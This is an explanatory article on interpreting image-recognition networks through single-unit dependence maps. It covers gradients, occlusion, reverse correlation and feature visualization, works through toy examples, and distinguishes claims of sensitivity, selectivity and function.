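# What a single unit's sensitivity to its inputs can and cannot show about a neural network

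## What is a unit, and what can its sensitivity be taken to show?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another through many small, similar calculations. In a network that recognizes images, the input is the brightness of every pixel, and the output is a score for each category, such as "beagle" or "fire truck". A unit is one of the small calculations in between, which takes in many numbers and puts out one. Training automatically adjusts the network's internal numbers until the scores are right on a large set of example images. These adjustments determine what each unit responds to. Nobody chooses this in advance, so people have to study a unit after training to find out what it does.

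One way to study a unit is to calculate how much its output depends on each pixel of a single image. Displayed as an image, these values form a dependence map. Some maps show a recognizable shape, such as a dog's face, which people may take as evidence that the network contains a dog detector. Many others look like static. What either kind of map can establish depends on what a unit is and on which of several different claims the map is meant to support.

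### From pixels to activations

Units come in layers. The first layer reads the pixels, each later layer reads the outputs of earlier ones, and the last layer produces the scores. The number that a unit outputs for a given input is its activation. For a basic unit the formula is:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the numbers arriving from the layer before, w₁ to wₙ are the unit's weights, and b is a constant. Training adjusts the weights and b. The function f is a nonlinearity, in the simplest case the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinearity, any number of layers would amount to a single weighted sum.

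*Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) works through a toy case with three inputs and no constant. The inputs are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the unit's weights are 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. The sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666, which is positive, so the activation is also 0.666. Almost all of it comes from the last input. Raising that input by 0.1 increases the activation by 0.101, while raising the middle input by 0.1 lowers it by 0.002. A unit's sensitivity is how much its activation changes when the input changes. Another unit in the same layer has weights of −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. Its sum is about −3.02, which is negative, so its activation is zero and stays at zero when any input changes slightly. A unit with large weights can therefore have no sensitivity at a particular input.

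If a unit reads the pixels directly, its sensitivity to each pixel is that pixel's weight, as long as the weighted sum is positive. In deeper layers, a pixel affects a unit along many paths, some of which pass through units that are at zero for one image but not for another. A deep unit's sensitivity to a pixel therefore depends on the image, and researchers compute it by tracing the effect of small changes through all the layers between. Even networks that are small by present standards have many units and weights to trace through. AlexNet, the 2012 network that showed that deep networks work well on photographs, has 8 layers and 60 million adjustable numbers, according to *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018). InceptionV1, a Google image network used in much of the work on single units, has around 10,000 distinct units by the count of Distill,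 an online journal of machine-learning research.

Most of the classic image networks are convolutional, which makes the word "unit" slightly ambiguous. In a convolutional layer, one set of weights slides across the image and repeats the same calculation at every position. The output is a grid of activations called a channel. If the weights detect floppy ears, the channel will have high values wherever a floppy ear appears in the picture. Feucht and Bau note that researchers disagree about whether "neuron" means the entire channel or one position in it. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an influential article on making pictures of what units respond to, uses both meanings and distinguishes them by index, with layer[x, y, z] for one position and layer[:, :, z] for the channel. "Unit" can cover either, because the weights are the same at every position. To get a single number for a channel, one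 can take the value at one position, or the average or maximum over the grid.

A layer of 500 units yields 500 activations for each image, which can be treated as a point in a space with 500 axes, one per unit. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of the layer's units. A single unit is the special case in which only one weight is nonzero (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020, *Zoom In*, glossary). Combinations can be as interpretable as single units. *Feature Visualization* added a "black and white" unit to a "mosaic" unit, synthesized an image to maximize the sum, and got a black-and-white mosaic. The weighted sum in the formula above also defines a direction in the previous layer, so each unit responds to a direction there. Training would rarely produce a unit that responds to just one unit in that layer. Researchers still study units singly, partly for historical reasons.

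### Receptive fields and the neuron doctrine

The habit of studying a unit through the inputs it responds to comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s neurophysiologists could do little more than record from one cell at a time, so the natural experiment was to find out what made that cell fire. In *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1959) put electrodes into the visual cortex of anaesthetized cats and shone small spots of light on a screen at different places in the animal's field of view. They marked where light raised a cell's firing and where it lowered it on sheets of paper fixed to the screen. They called the region where light affected the cell's firing its receptive field, a term from earlier work on the retina.

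In one cell's map, light suppressed firing in a long, narrow vertical strip and increased it in a region on either side. A large spot covering the whole field had no effect because the opposing regions cancelled out. Another cell had the reverse arrangement, with an excitatory strip in the middle. A vertical slit of light drove this cell strongly because it filled the strip and missed the flanks, whereas a horizontal slit had no effect because it covered a little of the strip and much of the flanks.

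This mapping worked because the effects of light roughly added up across the field. For such a cell, a map of where light matters nearly describes the stimulus that excites the cell most. The method had limits even in the cat's cortex, where some cells gave no usable response to stationary spots and Hubel and Wiesel had to use moving slits instead. The response of a unit many layers deep in an image network is much further from a simple sum of the effects of each part of the image.

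In 1972 the British neuroscientist Horace Barlow turned this approach into five "dogmas" in *Single Units and Sensation*. One was that perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level neurons, each representing a pattern of events about as complex as those a word symbolizes. Another was that an account of what single nerve cells respond to, and of how they influence one another, is "a complete enough description for functional understanding of the nervous system". The vision scientist David Marr objected, in a passage quoted in Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow*, that such an account leaves out what the computation is for. Many neuroscientists have since moved from studying single cells to studying populations of cells.

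Researchers on artificial networks adopted the method and much of its vocabulary from neuroscience. Barrett and colleagues call receptive-field analysis a canonical method in both fields. They note that "receptive field" usually means the region of stimuli that makes a cell fire, but has come to mean, more generally, the stimulus that makes the cell fire most. The term can therefore refer either to where input affects the cell or to what kind of input the cell responds to best.

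### Three claims about a dog unit

A unit deep in a network that classifies photographs might have a high activation on a photograph of a terrier in a garden, with a dependence map that shows the terrier's face. Someone might caption the map "This unit detects dogs." The example is realistic because InceptionV1 has to distinguish about a hundred dog breeds, and Olah and colleagues argue, with several kinds of evidence, that one of its units responds to dog heads in any pose. The caption could still mean at least three things.

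It could be a claim about **sensitivity**: on this photograph, the unit's activation depends on the pixels of the terrier's face. The map is direct evidence about this claim, which is false if painting over the face leaves the activation unchanged. The claim covers only one image, and usually only small changes to it, so it leaves open how the unit would respond to a photograph of a cat or a rug.

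It could be a claim about **selectivity**, meaning that the unit responds more to dogs than to other things. Testing this takes many photographs, with and without dogs. The claim fails if many images without dogs activate the unit just as strongly, or if many images of dogs don't activate it. *Feature Visualization* describes a unit of InceptionV1 that could have been mistaken for a dog-head detector. An image synthesized to excite the unit seemed to show the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. Further images, synthesized to differ from one another, included some without eyes, and what they had in common was mostly fur texture. One photograph that activated the unit showed a spoon whose colour and texture were similar to dog fur.

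How selective a unit is also depends on what "selective" means. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024) separate questions that the word tends to merge. Suppose s is whether a dog is present and r is the unit's activation. Entropy, H, is the uncertainty about a quantity in bits, and mutual information, I(s;r), is the number of bits by which knowing s or r reduces uncertainty about the other. The ratio I(s;r)/H(s) measures how well one can infer from the activation whether a dog is present. They call this ratio "sensitivity" too, but they mean sensitivity to a feature of the scene, not to pixels. The ratio I(s;r)/H(r), which they call "specificity", measures how much of the variation in the activation is accounted for by whether a dog is present.

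A unit can have a high inference ratio and a much lower specificity. Suppose half of all photographs contain a dog and, independently, half show a garden and half a room. The unit's activation is 0 for an empty room, 1 for an empty garden, 2 for a dog in a room and 3 for a dog in a garden. The activation always shows whether there is a dog, so the inference ratio is a perfect 1. But the activation has four equally likely values, which makes two bits of entropy, and the presence of a dog explains only one of them. Specificity is therefore one half, and the rest of the variation depends on whether the picture shows a garden or a room. If every dog in the test set stood in a garden and every picture without a dog showed a room, nobody could tell a dog unit from a garden unit. Pohl and colleagues make the same point with apples that are red whenever they are ripe. If colour is left out of the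 analysis, a response to redness looks like a response to ripeness.

A poor choice of images can also make a selective neuron look unselective. Studies of the visual brain typically test a neuron on hundreds to thousands of images, and *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a study of visual neurons in monkeys, warns that this may miss the images that matter. Neurons that had seemed uninterpretable can show clear selectivity once the images are more varied. Whether a neuron is judged selective or not always depends on what the experimenter tried.

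Finally, the caption could be a claim about **function**, meaning that the network uses this unit to recognize dogs. This is a causal claim about what happens downstream of the unit, and neither the dependence map nor any number of dog photographs gives direct evidence about it. If every weight connecting a unit to later layers were set to zero, its dependence map would stay the same and it could still respond only to dogs, but it would have no effect on the network's output.

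Cells in the brain raise the same difficulty. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* points out that saying one of Hubel and Wiesel's cells represents an edge assumes that other parts of the brain use that cell's firing. They might instead use a pattern across many cells, or the timing of the first spikes. The direct test is to intervene. Pohl and colleagues cite a 1990 experiment in which stimulating neurons that respond most to one direction of motion biased monkeys' reports of motion towards that direction. In an artificial network, the usual intervention is ablation, which fixes the unit's activation at zero or at its average. If the scores for dogs do not change, that counts against the claim about the unit's function, although other units may have compensated for the loss. If the scores for carpets get worse and those for dogs do not, the network uses the unit, but not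 for dogs. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe this last distinction as one between causal relevance and causal role, since an ablation can show that a unit matters without showing what it does.

These claims mostly do not imply one another. A unit that is selective for dogs must depend on some pixels in some images, or its activation could not differ between them, but those pixels may show grass rather than the dog. Sensitivity to a dog's face in one photograph does not imply selectivity, since the same unit may react as strongly to a hundred other things. Neither sensitivity nor selectivity implies function. Hu and colleagues write that selectivity and causal contribution "answer different questions". Still, it is easy to move from one claim to the next when the picture is good. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable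 interpretability research*, list the assumptions that pictures of single units encourage: that the picture is representative of the unit's behaviour, that the unit is responsible for a well-defined part of the task, and that the unit's behaviour is representative of the network's.

### Drawn at random or picked

That last assumption depends on how the unit was chosen. The choice doesn't matter if the dog unit is shown only to prove that such units exist, but it matters a great deal if the unit is shown as an example of what units in this network are like. Suppose only one unit in twenty gives a clear map. A network the size of InceptionV1 would still have 500 units with clear maps, and a paper could show twenty of them, which would be no evidence about the other 9,500 units. If twenty units drawn at random all gave clear maps, however, we could conclude with 95 percent confidence that more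 than 86 percent of the network's units do.

Hubel and Wiesel recorded from several hundred cells but based their findings on 45, each of which took between two and nine hours to study. They wrote that the sample was small and perhaps biased, since their electrodes might have missed smaller cells and cells that were silent without stimulation, so they declined to sort the receptive fields into types. Researchers who study artificial networks have less reason to rely on a selected sample, because they can record every unit's response to any input they like. Some still select their examples, and sometimes they disclose it. *Feature Visualization* states in a caption that the random directions shown were "hand-picked for interpretability". Leavitt and Morcos want authors to also show where an example falls in the distribution of whatever it is meant to illustrate.

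Units can also differ so much that no typical one exists. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) compares language models' "Rosetta neurons", which have close counterparts in separately trained models, with the rest of their neurons. Selectivity here means how far a neuron's effect on the output concentrates on a few words of the vocabulary. In larger models the Rosetta neurons are more selective on average, while the selectivity of the rest stays near zero, so a gallery of neurons from one group would misrepresent the other.

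Picking can even undermine the claim about the picked unit itself. If a unit with no particular connection to dogs has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a dog-like map on a given photograph, a search through 10,000 such units will turn up about ten dog-like maps by chance. To find out whether a unit is one of these, we can test it on photographs that weren't used to choose it.

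## How is a map of a unit's dependence on pixels made?

To find out how much a unit's activation depends on a pixel, we can calculate the effect of a tiny change in the pixel's brightness, cover the pixel up, or show the network thousands of random images and check whether the activation tends to be higher when the pixel is bright. These methods can give very different maps of the same unit, and a unit that sees only three pixels is enough to show why. Suppose the pixels form a row and have brightnesses x₁, x₂ and x₃. Two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, read the pixels, and the unit we want to map, with activation a, reads h₁ and h₂:

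h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₃ − x₂)

a = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 1)

So h₁ is active when the left pixel is brighter than the middle one, and h₂ is active when the right pixel is. The mapped unit responds when these two brightness differences add up to more than 1, and responds most to a dark pixel between two bright ones. On the image (2, 0, 2), h₁ and h₂ are both 2, and a is 3.

### The gradient at one image

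The unit's sensitivity to pixel j is the partial derivative ∂a/∂xⱼ, the rate at which its activation a changes as the pixel's value xⱼ changes and the other pixels stay fixed. The gradient is the list of these derivatives for all pixels.

An algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradient by working backwards from the unit. At (2, 0, 2), the sum h₁ + h₂ − 1 is positive, so a small increase in h₁ or h₂ raises a by the same amount. Brightening the left pixel raises h₁, and brightening the right pixel raises h₂. Brightening the middle pixel lowers both, so its two effects of −1 add up to −2, and the gradient is (1, −2, 1). A deep network has many more paths, but the procedure is the same. At each step back, the algorithm multiplies by the weights and blocks any path through a ReLU whose output is zero for this image.

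The same unit has different gradients on other images. At (2, 0.5, 0), the right pixel is darker than the middle one, so h₂ is zero and contributes nothing to the gradient, which is (1, −1, 0). At (0.5, 0, 0.2), h₁ and h₂ add up to only 0.7, so the mapped unit is at zero. Its gradient is then zero for every pixel, and the map is blank.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, made maps of this kind for photographs. They justified them by treating the network as approximately linear near one image. If gⱼ is the derivative for pixel j at the image x⁰, then for images close to x⁰:

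a(x) ≈ a(x⁰) + g₁(x₁ − x⁰₁) + g₂(x₂ − x⁰₂) + …

For a linear unit, the gradient's prediction is exact for every image. For other units, it can fail when the change is large. From (2, 0, 2), the gradient predicts that raising the middle pixel to 2 will lower the activation by 4, but the activation starts at 3 and cannot go below zero, so it falls by only 3. From (0.5, 0, 0.2), the gradient predicts that changing any pixel will make no difference, but raising the right pixel to 1 raises the activation to 0.5.

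Simonyan and colleagues mapped class scores, which are the activations of the network's last units, but the same calculation works for a unit in any layer. A colour photograph has three numbers per pixel, so they took the absolute value of each derivative and kept the largest of the three. This gives one value per pixel and needs only a single backward pass. Taking absolute values discards the signs, which turns (1, −2, 1) into (1, 2, 1).

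When a map keeps the sign, it is easy to misread. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of the textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, explains that a positive value means brightening the pixel would raise the output, and a negative value means brightening it would lower the output. A negative value does not mean that the pixel is currently lowering the activation. At (2, 0, 2), the middle pixel has a derivative of −2, but it is already completely black, which is the best brightness for this unit.

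### Averages over many images

Since the gradient changes from image to image, a natural next step is to average it over many images. If gⱼ(i) is the derivative for pixel j at image i, and there are N images, the three usual averages are:

signed mean = (1/N) Σᵢ gⱼ(i)

mean absolute value = (1/N) Σᵢ |gⱼ(i)|

root mean square = √[(1/N) Σᵢ gⱼ(i)²]

The signed mean can hide a pixel whose effect changes direction. In *NeuralSens*, which describes software for such calculations, Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2020) trained a small network on random inputs to predict Y = X₁² − 0.5X₂, plus a little noise. They also included an input, X₃, that was unrelated to Y. The derivative of X₁² is 2X₁, which is negative as often as it is positive, so the signed mean for X₁ was about 0. It was also about 0 for the irrelevant X₃, although X₁ affects the output most. The standard deviation of the derivatives did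 distinguish the two inputs, at about 2 for X₁ and 0.03 for X₃. The same problem would arise with an image unit that responds to an edge regardless of which side is brighter. Its derivatives would cancel, and its average map could be blank where the unit is most sensitive.

Absolute and squared averages avoid this, but they no longer show whether brightening a pixel raises or lowers the activation. They also rank pixels differently. Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues (2023), in *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks*, treat them as members of one family:

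M(α) = [(1/N) Σᵢ |gⱼ(i)|^α]^(1/α)

M(α) is the mean absolute value when α is 1 and the root mean square when α is 2, and it approaches the largest absolute value on any image as α grows. Suppose one pixel has a derivative of 0.1 on each of 100 images, and another has a derivative of 5 on one image and 0 on the other 99. The first pixel matters more by mean absolute value (0.1 against 0.05), but the second matters five times as much by root mean square and fifty times as much by maximum. Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues suggest plotting M(α) over the whole range of α so that inputs that matter in only a few cases stand out.

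The average also depends on the choice of images. Over the three images used so far, the average signed gradient of the three-pixel unit is about (0.67, −1, 0.33). The formula treats the left and right pixels identically, but the left one appears to matter twice as much, only because the sample contains an image with a bright left pixel and a dark right one but not its mirror image. Photographs add another problem. If a unit depends on dogs' faces, and the face is in a different place in every photograph, averaging will spread that dependence across the whole region of the image that affects the unit.

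### Covering parts of the image

Occlusion measures the effect of a large change directly. One replaces a pixel, or a patch of pixels, with some baseline value and records how far the activation falls:

Dⱼ = a(x) − a(x with pixel j set to the baseline)

At (2, 0, 2), setting each pixel to 0 in turn lowers the activation by 2, 0 and 2. Occlusion shows no effect at the middle pixel, where the gradient is largest, because that pixel was already 0. With a baseline of 1 instead of 0, the same image gives 1, 2 and 1, so the middle pixel matters most. With a baseline of 2, the map is (0, 3, 0), so only the middle pixel matters. The table shows the results for all three images, with negative numbers where the activation rises.

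| Image | Activation | Gradient | Fall when each pixel is set to 0 | Fall when each pixel is set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 2) | 3 | (1, −2, 1) | (2, 0, 2) | (1, 2, 1) |
| (2, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 | (1, −1, 0) | (0.5, −0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, −0.5) |
| (0.5, 0, 0.2) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (−0.2, 0, −0.5) |

A linear unit shows why gradient and occlusion maps differ. Its gradient for a pixel is the weight wⱼ, while occlusion gives wⱼ(xⱼ − baseline), the weight times the difference between the pixel's value and the baseline. The gradient measures the effect of a slight change to the pixel, and occlusion measures the effect of the pixel having its present value instead of the baseline value. Neither is wrong, but an occlusion map means little if the reader doesn't know the baseline. At (2, 0.5, 0), for example, even the sign of the middle pixel's occlusion value depends on the baseline.

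Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs. At each position they recorded the probability that the network gave to the correct class and the total activation of one channel in the last convolutional layer, chosen because it responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph. In a picture of a Pomeranian, covering the dog's face lowered both the channel's activation and the probability of "pomeranian". In a picture of a car, the channel depended on some lettering on the car, while the probability depended most on the wheel. In another picture, the channel depended on faces, while the probability depended on a dog. Even the most active channel in a layer can therefore depend on different pixels than the network's decision does.

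A grey square also adds something to the picture, namely a grey square with four sharp edges, and a unit may react to that. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, fill the patch with plausible content instead. In their method, prediction difference analysis, one takes a patch of 10 by 10 pixels, fills it with random content ten times, and averages the network's output over the ten versions. The difference between the original output and this average is the patch's relevance. The patch then moves on, and each pixel finally receives the average relevance of all the patches that contained it. For class probabilities, they measure the difference in the logarithm of the odds. For a hidden unit they use the plain difference in activation:

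relevance = a(x) − average of a(x with the patch refilled)

The random content can come from the same place in other photographs, or from a statistical model of what is likely given the surrounding pixels. Zintgraf and colleagues prefer the statistical model because its maps concentrate more on the object. But it changes what the map measures, because a pixel now gets a high value only if the output depends on it and it is hard to predict from its neighbours. If a unit depends on fur, a patch in the middle of an animal's furry flank might get a low value, because the model would replace it with more fur.

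*A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (Zintgraf, Cohen and Welling, 2016), an earlier version of the work, compares the top 5 percent of pixels marked by gradient with the top 5 percent marked by refilling single pixels, for the same AlexNet class scores. The gradient mostly marked the object itself, whereas refilling marked its outline. This may be because pixels on an outline are harder to predict from their neighbours than pixels inside a uniform surface.

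Zintgraf and colleagues also applied their method to hidden channels of InceptionV1. They made a map for every position in a channel and averaged the maps. One channel from the middle of the network depended mostly on animals' eyes, and another mostly on the background. The researchers chose their pictures from a small set to show a range of results, so these examples don't show how often the method finds something so clear. The method is also slow, taking about 30 minutes to analyse a single image with InceptionV1, whereas a gradient needs one backward pass.

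The size of the patch matters because one pixel can make up for the loss of another. *Saliency Maps* describes a unit whose activation is x₁ + x₂, up to a limit of 1. At (1, 1), the gradient is zero, and setting either pixel to 0 changes nothing because the other keeps the activation at 1. Setting both to 0 lowers the activation to 0. A map made from large patches can therefore show dependence that a map made from small ones misses. Zintgraf and colleagues found that replacing even a single pixel had a measurable effect on the output, but that the signs in such maps were hard to interpret. Larger patches gave smoother, more readable maps, until the patches became so large that the maps blurred.

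Occlusion also offers a way around the problem of moving objects. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, took the images that activated a unit most from a set of 200,000. They made about 5,000 copies of each image, each with a small random patch in a different place, and recorded how much each patch changed the activation. They then centred each map on the position where the channel had responded most strongly, and averaged the maps to show how large an area the unit depends on. In the last convolutional layer of a network trained to recognize scenes, this area was about 72 pixels across, although the network's wiring would allow 195. (*Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) also found that units depend on a smaller area than the wiring allows.) Centring the maps does not align the noses and ears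 inside them, so the average shows the extent of the dependence much better than its pattern. And since Zhou and colleagues used only images with high activations, the average describes the unit only when the unit responds strongly.

### Reverse correlation

Neuroscientists can't compute a gradient for a living cell, so they developed a method that needs only inputs and responses. They show the cell many images of random noise and average them, giving each image a weight equal to the response it caused. This is called reverse correlation. For a unit with activation a(i) on noise image i, the value of the map at pixel j is:

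Fⱼ = (1/N) Σᵢ a(i) xⱼ(i)

Pixels that tend to be bright when the activation is high get positive values, and pixels that tend to be dark get negative ones. (Brightness here is measured from the average grey, so it can be negative.)

For a linear unit, a = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, this recovers the weights if every pixel varies independently with mean 0 and variance σ². Fⱼ is the average of a times xⱼ over many noise images. The terms that contain a different pixel average to zero because the pixels are independent and have mean 0, and b times xⱼ averages to zero because xⱼ has mean 0. This leaves wⱼ times the average of xⱼ², so Fⱼ = wⱼσ². Dividing by σ² gives the weight from the unit's inputs and outputs alone.

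The method also works for a unit that passes one weighted sum through a nonlinearity such as a ReLU, if the noise is Gaussian (each pixel follows a bell curve). The map has the right pattern, though not necessarily the right scale. Rajan and Bialek (2013), in *Maximally Informative "Stimulus Energies" in the Analysis of Neural Responses*, emphasize that this is a theorem that holds for any nonlinearity. One exception is a nonlinearity that responds equally to an image and its negative, because the two cancel in the average.

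The accuracy of the map depends on the choice of noise. Lesica, Ishii and colleagues (2008), in *Estimating Receptive Fields from Responses to Natural Stimuli with Asymmetric Intensity Distributions*, simulated a neuron that gives two successive brightness values the weights 0.3 and −0.15 and then applies a ReLU. With Gaussian noise, reverse correlation found the right pattern. It found the wrong one when successive values were correlated, and also when they were independent but had a lopsided distribution, with many low values and a few very high ones. A standard correction for correlations fixed the error caused by correlation but not the one caused by the lopsided distribution. Natural scenes have both correlated values and lopsided distributions. According to *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals*, reverse correlation can still be used with such scenes if the response is linear,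 but it fails when the response has a threshold.

Reverse correlation is closely related to the averaged gradient. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, prove that for Gaussian noise with independent pixels:

average of ∂a/∂xⱼ = covariance of xⱼ and a / σ²

When the noise is centred on plain grey, the right-hand side is the reverse-correlation map. This map is therefore an average of gradients over noise images, with their signs kept, so effects in opposite directions cancel. For example, a unit with the activation |x₁ − x₂| depends on both pixels, but its map is zero everywhere. If the noise is instead centred on a photograph, the left-hand side is the map produced by SmoothGrad, a common method for making gradients less noisy.

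Even a map with a clear pattern can leave out some of a unit's structure. On a noise image, the three-pixel unit has a gradient of (1, −2, 1), (1, −1, 0), (0, −1, 1) or zero. The left and right pixels are interchangeable, so reverse correlation gives some multiple of (1, −2, 1). A simpler unit, max(0, x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ − 1), has a map with the same pattern, but at (2, 0.5, 0) its activation is 0, while ours is 0.5. Rajan and Bialek describe a similar difficulty with the brain's "complex cells", which respond to an edge at a certain angle anywhere within a fairly large area. No single pattern of bright and dark pixels can describe such a cell, and a unit that responds to dogs' heads in any position is at least as hard to describe this way.

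In *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, Borji and Lin (2019) applied reverse correlation to artificial networks that recognized handwritten digits or small colour pictures, using a million random images for each network. They report that the filters recovered from noise were the same as the networks' learned weights, as the mathematics predicts for units that read the pixels directly. In deeper layers of the network for colour pictures, some ReLU units gave no usable map, so Borji and Lin replaced the ReLUs with a nonlinearity that does not cut off at zero.

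Random images may never contain what a deep unit responds to. Borji and Lin also gave a million random images, with faint structure added, to a large network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The network assigned none of them to 564 of those classes. The method is still useful for units nearer the input. In November 2025, *Emergence of sparse coding, balance and decorrelation* used it with 100,000 noise images to map the units of a trained model of the primary visual cortex.

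One of Borji and Lin's results gives a reason not to judge maps by eye. For each digit, they averaged the noise images that a network had classified as that digit. Most of the averages from a convolutional network looked like the digits, but those from logistic regression, a much simpler linear classifier, did not. They then used the averages as templates and classified real digits by the template they matched best. The templates that looked like digits were right 25.8 percent of the time and the ones that did not were right 47.6 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

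### Images that excite a unit

Researchers often show two other kinds of picture alongside dependence maps. A unit's top-activating images are the images in a dataset that activate it most, found by running the whole dataset through the network. A feature visualization is an image synthesized to make the unit's activation as high as possible. Both show what strongly activates the unit, but not which pixels it depends on.

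Zeiler and Fergus displayed the nine image patches that most strongly activated each of several randomly chosen channels. For one channel in the last convolutional layer, the patches seemed to have little in common. They then traced the activations back to the pixels, using a method that differs from the gradient only in how it treats ReLUs, and found that the channel was responding to grass in the background. Someone who looked only at the patches would probably have focused on the objects in the foreground.

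Feature visualization uses the same gradient as a dependence map, but over and over again. One starts with some image, computes the gradient, changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats. The weights of the network stay fixed throughout. Simonyan and colleagues started from a blank image and looked for the image x that maximizes:

a(x) − λ(x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²)

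They did this for class scores, but a can be the activation of any unit. The second term is a penalty that keeps the pixel values from growing without limit, and λ sets its strength. For a linear unit, the best image is the weights divided by 2λ, so feature visualization, the gradient and reverse correlation all produce the same pattern, the unit's weights. The three methods produce different patterns when the unit is not linear.

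Suppose the pixels of the three-pixel unit can range from 0 to 2. The image that activates it most is (2, 0, 2), which is also the top-activating image of the three in the table. This image doesn't show that a bright left pixel next to two black ones is enough to activate the unit. Zeiler and Fergus object that synthesized images in general give no information about how the input can vary while the unit keeps responding. They add that the procedure needs a carefully chosen starting image. If it started from (0.5, 0, 0.2), where the gradient is zero, it would never change the image.

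### What to state with a map

A map depends heavily on how it was made, so its caption should describe the method. It should identify the image and how the researchers chose it, or the images they averaged over and the kind of average they used. For a channel, it should also specify whether the map covers one position or all positions together. If the map has signs, the caption should explain them, since a negative gradient means that brightening the pixel would lower the activation, while a negative occlusion value means that covering the pixel raised the activation. For an occlusion map, the caption should also include the baseline and patch size.

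Some researchers multiply the gradient by each pixel's brightness before they display it. For the three-pixel unit at (2, 0, 2), this turns the gradient (1, −2, 1) into (2, 0, 2), so the pixel the unit is most sensitive to disappears from the map. *SmoothGrad* (2017) notes that black pixels can never show up in such a map, and that an edge in the photograph can produce an edge in the map even if the gradient has none. Multiplying by brightness may therefore be part of why such a map looks like the photograph.

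A few pixels often have much larger gradients than the rest, so if the brightest colour stands for the largest value, the map may come out almost entirely black. *SmoothGrad* recommends capping the values at the 99th percentile. In a map of 224 by 224 pixels, this gives the top 500 or so the same colour and leaves the rest of the colour range for the other pixels. Scaling each map separately can also make a unit with tiny sensitivities look as responsive as one with large ones.

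Finally, the caption should state whether the map shows the unit before or after its nonlinearity. At (0.5, 0, 0.2), the three-pixel unit has a blank gradient map, but only because its last step replaces −0.3 with zero. Before that step the gradient is (1, −2, 1), the same as at (2, 0, 2). The same issue arises with class scores, which the network usually converts into probabilities that add up to 1, so evidence for one class counts against the others. Zintgraf and colleagues mapped the three highest-scoring classes for a picture of an elephant, all of them kinds of elephant. The three maps looked much alike before the conversion but differed after it, showing that the ears distinguished one kind of elephant from the other two.

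## When does a map show a clear pattern, and was the pattern learned?

A dependence map can show a clear pattern for reasons unrelated to training. A network's wiring makes some pixels matter more than others even before training, and some mapping methods copy the outline of the photograph into the map. To test whether training produced a pattern, researchers repeat the analysis on an untrained control, a network with random weights. Many of the best-known patterns come from studies of trained networks without this control.

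### Where clear patterns appear

Units that receive the pixels directly are the easiest to map, because their weights can be displayed as the map. Burger, Schuler and Harmeling (2012), in *Image denoising with multi-layer perceptrons, part 2*, displayed these weights for networks they had trained to remove noise from small patches of photographs. One network had a single hidden layer of 2,047 units, each receiving a patch of 17 by 17 pixels. The weights of many units resembled Gabor filters, which are striped patterns that fade towards their borders and respond to edges or stripes at a particular angle. Other units depended on only a few pixels, so their maps showed a dot. Most units had one of these two patterns, and the maps of the rest looked like noise.

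Some maps looked noisy partly because of how they were displayed. Burger and colleagues had scaled each picture separately, and the noisy units were the ones whose weights varied least from pixel to pixel. The scaling stretched these tiny differences over the whole range from black to white. A unit with nearly equal weights measures the average brightness of its patch, a simple feature, but its map looked like static.

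Networks with more hidden layers removed noise better, but their first-layer weights were harder to interpret. Many of the maps looked noisy with two hidden layers, and they looked noisier with four. So noisy maps don't mean that a network works badly. Within a single network, however, the more useful units tended to have clearer patterns. In their best network, Burger and colleagues repeatedly kept 1,500 first-layer units and replaced each remaining unit's weights with the average of those weights. The units that did best in this test mostly had clear, large-scale patterns, and those that did worst looked noisier.

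Testolin, Piccolini and Suweis (2018), in *Deep learning systems as complex networks*, mapped deeper units as well. They used a deep belief network, which learns the statistical structure of its inputs without any labels, and trained it on 60,000 handwritten digits. Some first-layer units had maps with short strokes or rings, and others had fuzzy, blurred blobs. For a unit m in the third hidden layer, they multiplied the weights along every path from pixel i to the unit and added up the products:

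map value at pixel i = Σⱼ Σₗ w¹ᵢⱼ w²ⱼₗ w³ₗₘ

Here w¹, w² and w³ are the weights of the three layers, and j and l index the units in the first two hidden layers. The formula leaves out the nonlinearities, so it only approximates what the unit depends on. Some of the deeper maps showed edges and digit shapes, but many of the 2,000 units in the third hidden layer had exactly the same map. Testolin and colleagues call these "dead units" and suggest that the layer may have been larger than necessary.

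In *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017) studied a network trained on photographs. For each unit, they took up to 100 of the images that activated it most, cropped each image to the region the unit receives input from, and averaged the crops, giving more weight to those with higher activations. In the first layer, the averages showed edges of various angles and colours. Those in the second layer also showed textures, bars and curves, and those in deeper layers showed dog faces, human faces, cars and flowers. Other units had blurred averages, which Rafegas and colleagues attribute to large differences between the crops. They do not report how many units this affected.

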